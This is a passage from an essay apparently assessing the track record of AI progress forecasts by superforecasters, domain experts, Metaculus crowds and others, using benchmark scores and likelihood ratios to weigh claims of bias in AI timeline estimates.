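| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
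| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | – |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts came closer on every question. If the experts' ties to effective altruism had made them expect too much progress, their forecasts should have been less accurate than the other group's.

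The last column gives the likelihood ratio for each result, which shows how much more a reader should trust the experts on AI after seeing it. The four results aren't independent. Language models improved faster than expected, and that one surprise probably raised all four. If they count as a single observation, the ratio is about 3, which would turn even odds that the experts had the better picture of AI progress into 75%. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would give about 65, and even odds would become 98%.

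The climate questions suggest another reason for caution. The experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.6 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

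People who specialise in a technology may be biased towards expecting rapid progress in it. That bias would have made experts' AI forecasts more accurate, because AI did progress rapidly, but it would have made their climate technology forecasts less accurate. The experts' better AI forecasts therefore don't show that they were unbiased.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

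Individual forecasters still did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Even the combined forecasts did no better than the trend rule. This is mildly encouraging for compute-based timeline models, which mostly extrapolate trends. But the rules did well partly because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen. A trend is also much more likely to hold for two years than for thirty.

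### Other forecasts of AI progress

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus, a site that combines forecasts from members of the public. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. To look for bias, Prieto found the percentile of the crowd's predicted range at which each true answer fell. These percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100 if the crowd is unbiased, and bunch near the top if it expects too little progress.

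Across all questions, the percentiles were spread about evenly, but only because underestimates and overestimates cancelled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. It may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies.

Prieto doubted that all the measures were relevant. Some of the computing questions, for example, concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers published in six months may depend on when conferences are held. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT.

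The crowd wasn't very accurate either. Its average score was 0.70, where 0 is the score for treating every answer in the allowed range as equally likely. The average for comparable questions on all subjects was 2.17. Forecasts made about two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead, which is slightly reassuring about longer-range forecasts.

A smaller set of Metaculus questions from late 2019 and early 2020 bears more directly on the charge of bias, because the forecasters were a mix of the site's best performers and AI safety experts. Their answers to the 34 resolved questions showed no sign of bias in either direction. On questions that asked for a number, they averaged 1.77, well above the later tournament's score, but there were only 11 of these. Prieto also doesn't separate the safety experts' results from those of the other forecasters.

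The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt also commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores, including from superforecasters on the prediction platform Hypermind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the results for 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters and AI experts systematically underestimated the scores, and on tests such as MATH the true score was far in the tail of their predictions. The Hypermind superforecasters had the largest errors. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those on Metaculus were the best calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities came closest to how often the predicted outcomes occurred. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

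Steinhardt's results repeat the XPT's result with different forecasts. Superforecasters earned the title mainly by answering questions about politics and economics, where it is usually right to assume that things will change slowly. That habit seems to have made their forecasts of AI benchmarks less accurate. Their late dates for TAI therefore can't be used as a neutral standard to show that Cotra's are biased, although Steinhardt's results don't show how late a neutral forecast would be.

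Some forecasts have been about right, while others have been too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. For FrontierMath, the benchmark that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The forecasts were also about right for RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks. But they were 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 points too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use.

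### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent comparison, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (24 October 2026), covers 18 months of forecasts by the public, superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and Todd himself. Superforecasters and the public expected far too little progress, and AI experts did better but were still too low. Most of the forecasters who expected too much were leaders of AI companies, and they were only slightly too early. Todd estimates that a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to eighteen.

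| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
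| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still much too low. He blames this partly on his choice of trend. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often picked a number halfway between the old rate and the new one in case the change didn't last, but it did. This is a good reason to be careful with the finding that extrapolating trends works well, since a forecaster first has to choose the trend.

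The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had estimated a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted such progress, and Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". The survey respondents had all published at leading conferences, so a scientific reputation and distance from the timeline modelers did not prevent a large error.

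Todd isn't a neutral judge. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, and argued in a March 2025 article that AGI might well arrive by 2030. He also chose which forecasts to score. But readers can check most of the numbers, and he included his own failures. His forecast that the leading AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may also turn out too high.

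Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, citing its own team's estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The 10% to 30% lag matters more for later events, because a small delay in automating AI research would postpone everything that depends on it. *AI 2027* describes the course of events its team considered most likely, but the team's median dates were later, so the scenario's pace isn't a fair test of those medians.

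### From benchmarks to dates

People who expected rapid progress have so far been more accurate about AI's capabilities, but TAI depends on AI's effect on the world, which Cotra measured by economic growth. Todd and most of the forecasters he scored expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. In 2023, Prieto found a similar gap between test scores and measures of the wider world. If the bottlenecks economists describe turn out to be serious, someone who predicted every benchmark correctly could still be decades wrong about TAI.

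The record also comes almost entirely from after 2019, when AI was advancing quickly, so it contains no long stretch in which enthusiasts could have been badly wrong. A forecaster who has said "soon" every year since 1999 therefore deserves little credit for good results in the 2020s. Over longer periods, some enthusiasts were badly wrong, including Yudkowsky in his teenage forecast of superintelligence and Henry Markram in his promise of a simulated brain.

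Bias may also affect long-range forecasts most, because nobody will be proved wrong for decades. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the XPT participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were. The paper suggests that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of an embarrassing result. If so, people who forecast benchmarks well could still be biased about 2050. But the finding concerns how dangerous AI is, and the worried participants might have been right about that.

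The correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk was close to zero, so the institute could not use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range views to trust, as it had hoped to do. In a later project, it brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger from AI, with one side putting the risk of extinction by 2100 at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer, but even the best one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Both sides gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically important fields by 2100, so they disagreed mostly about what such AI would do, and how soon.

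More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the five AI experts gave it 9%. If he has said it by then, that would be strong evidence in the experts' favour, because they gave it nine times the probability. If he hasn't, that would barely count against them, because they gave that outcome 91% and the superforecasters gave it 99%, a ratio of only 1.09. It would count much more heavily against someone who had been 90% sure of AGI by 2030.

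The institute could test the charge of bias more directly with data it already has. It knows which participants had attended an effective altruism meetup, so it could compare their AI forecasts with those of other experts in the same field. If the attendees overestimated AI on the questions that resolve in 2030 and the other experts did not, that would be better evidence of a shared bias than any comparison between experts and superforecasters, who differ in too many other ways.
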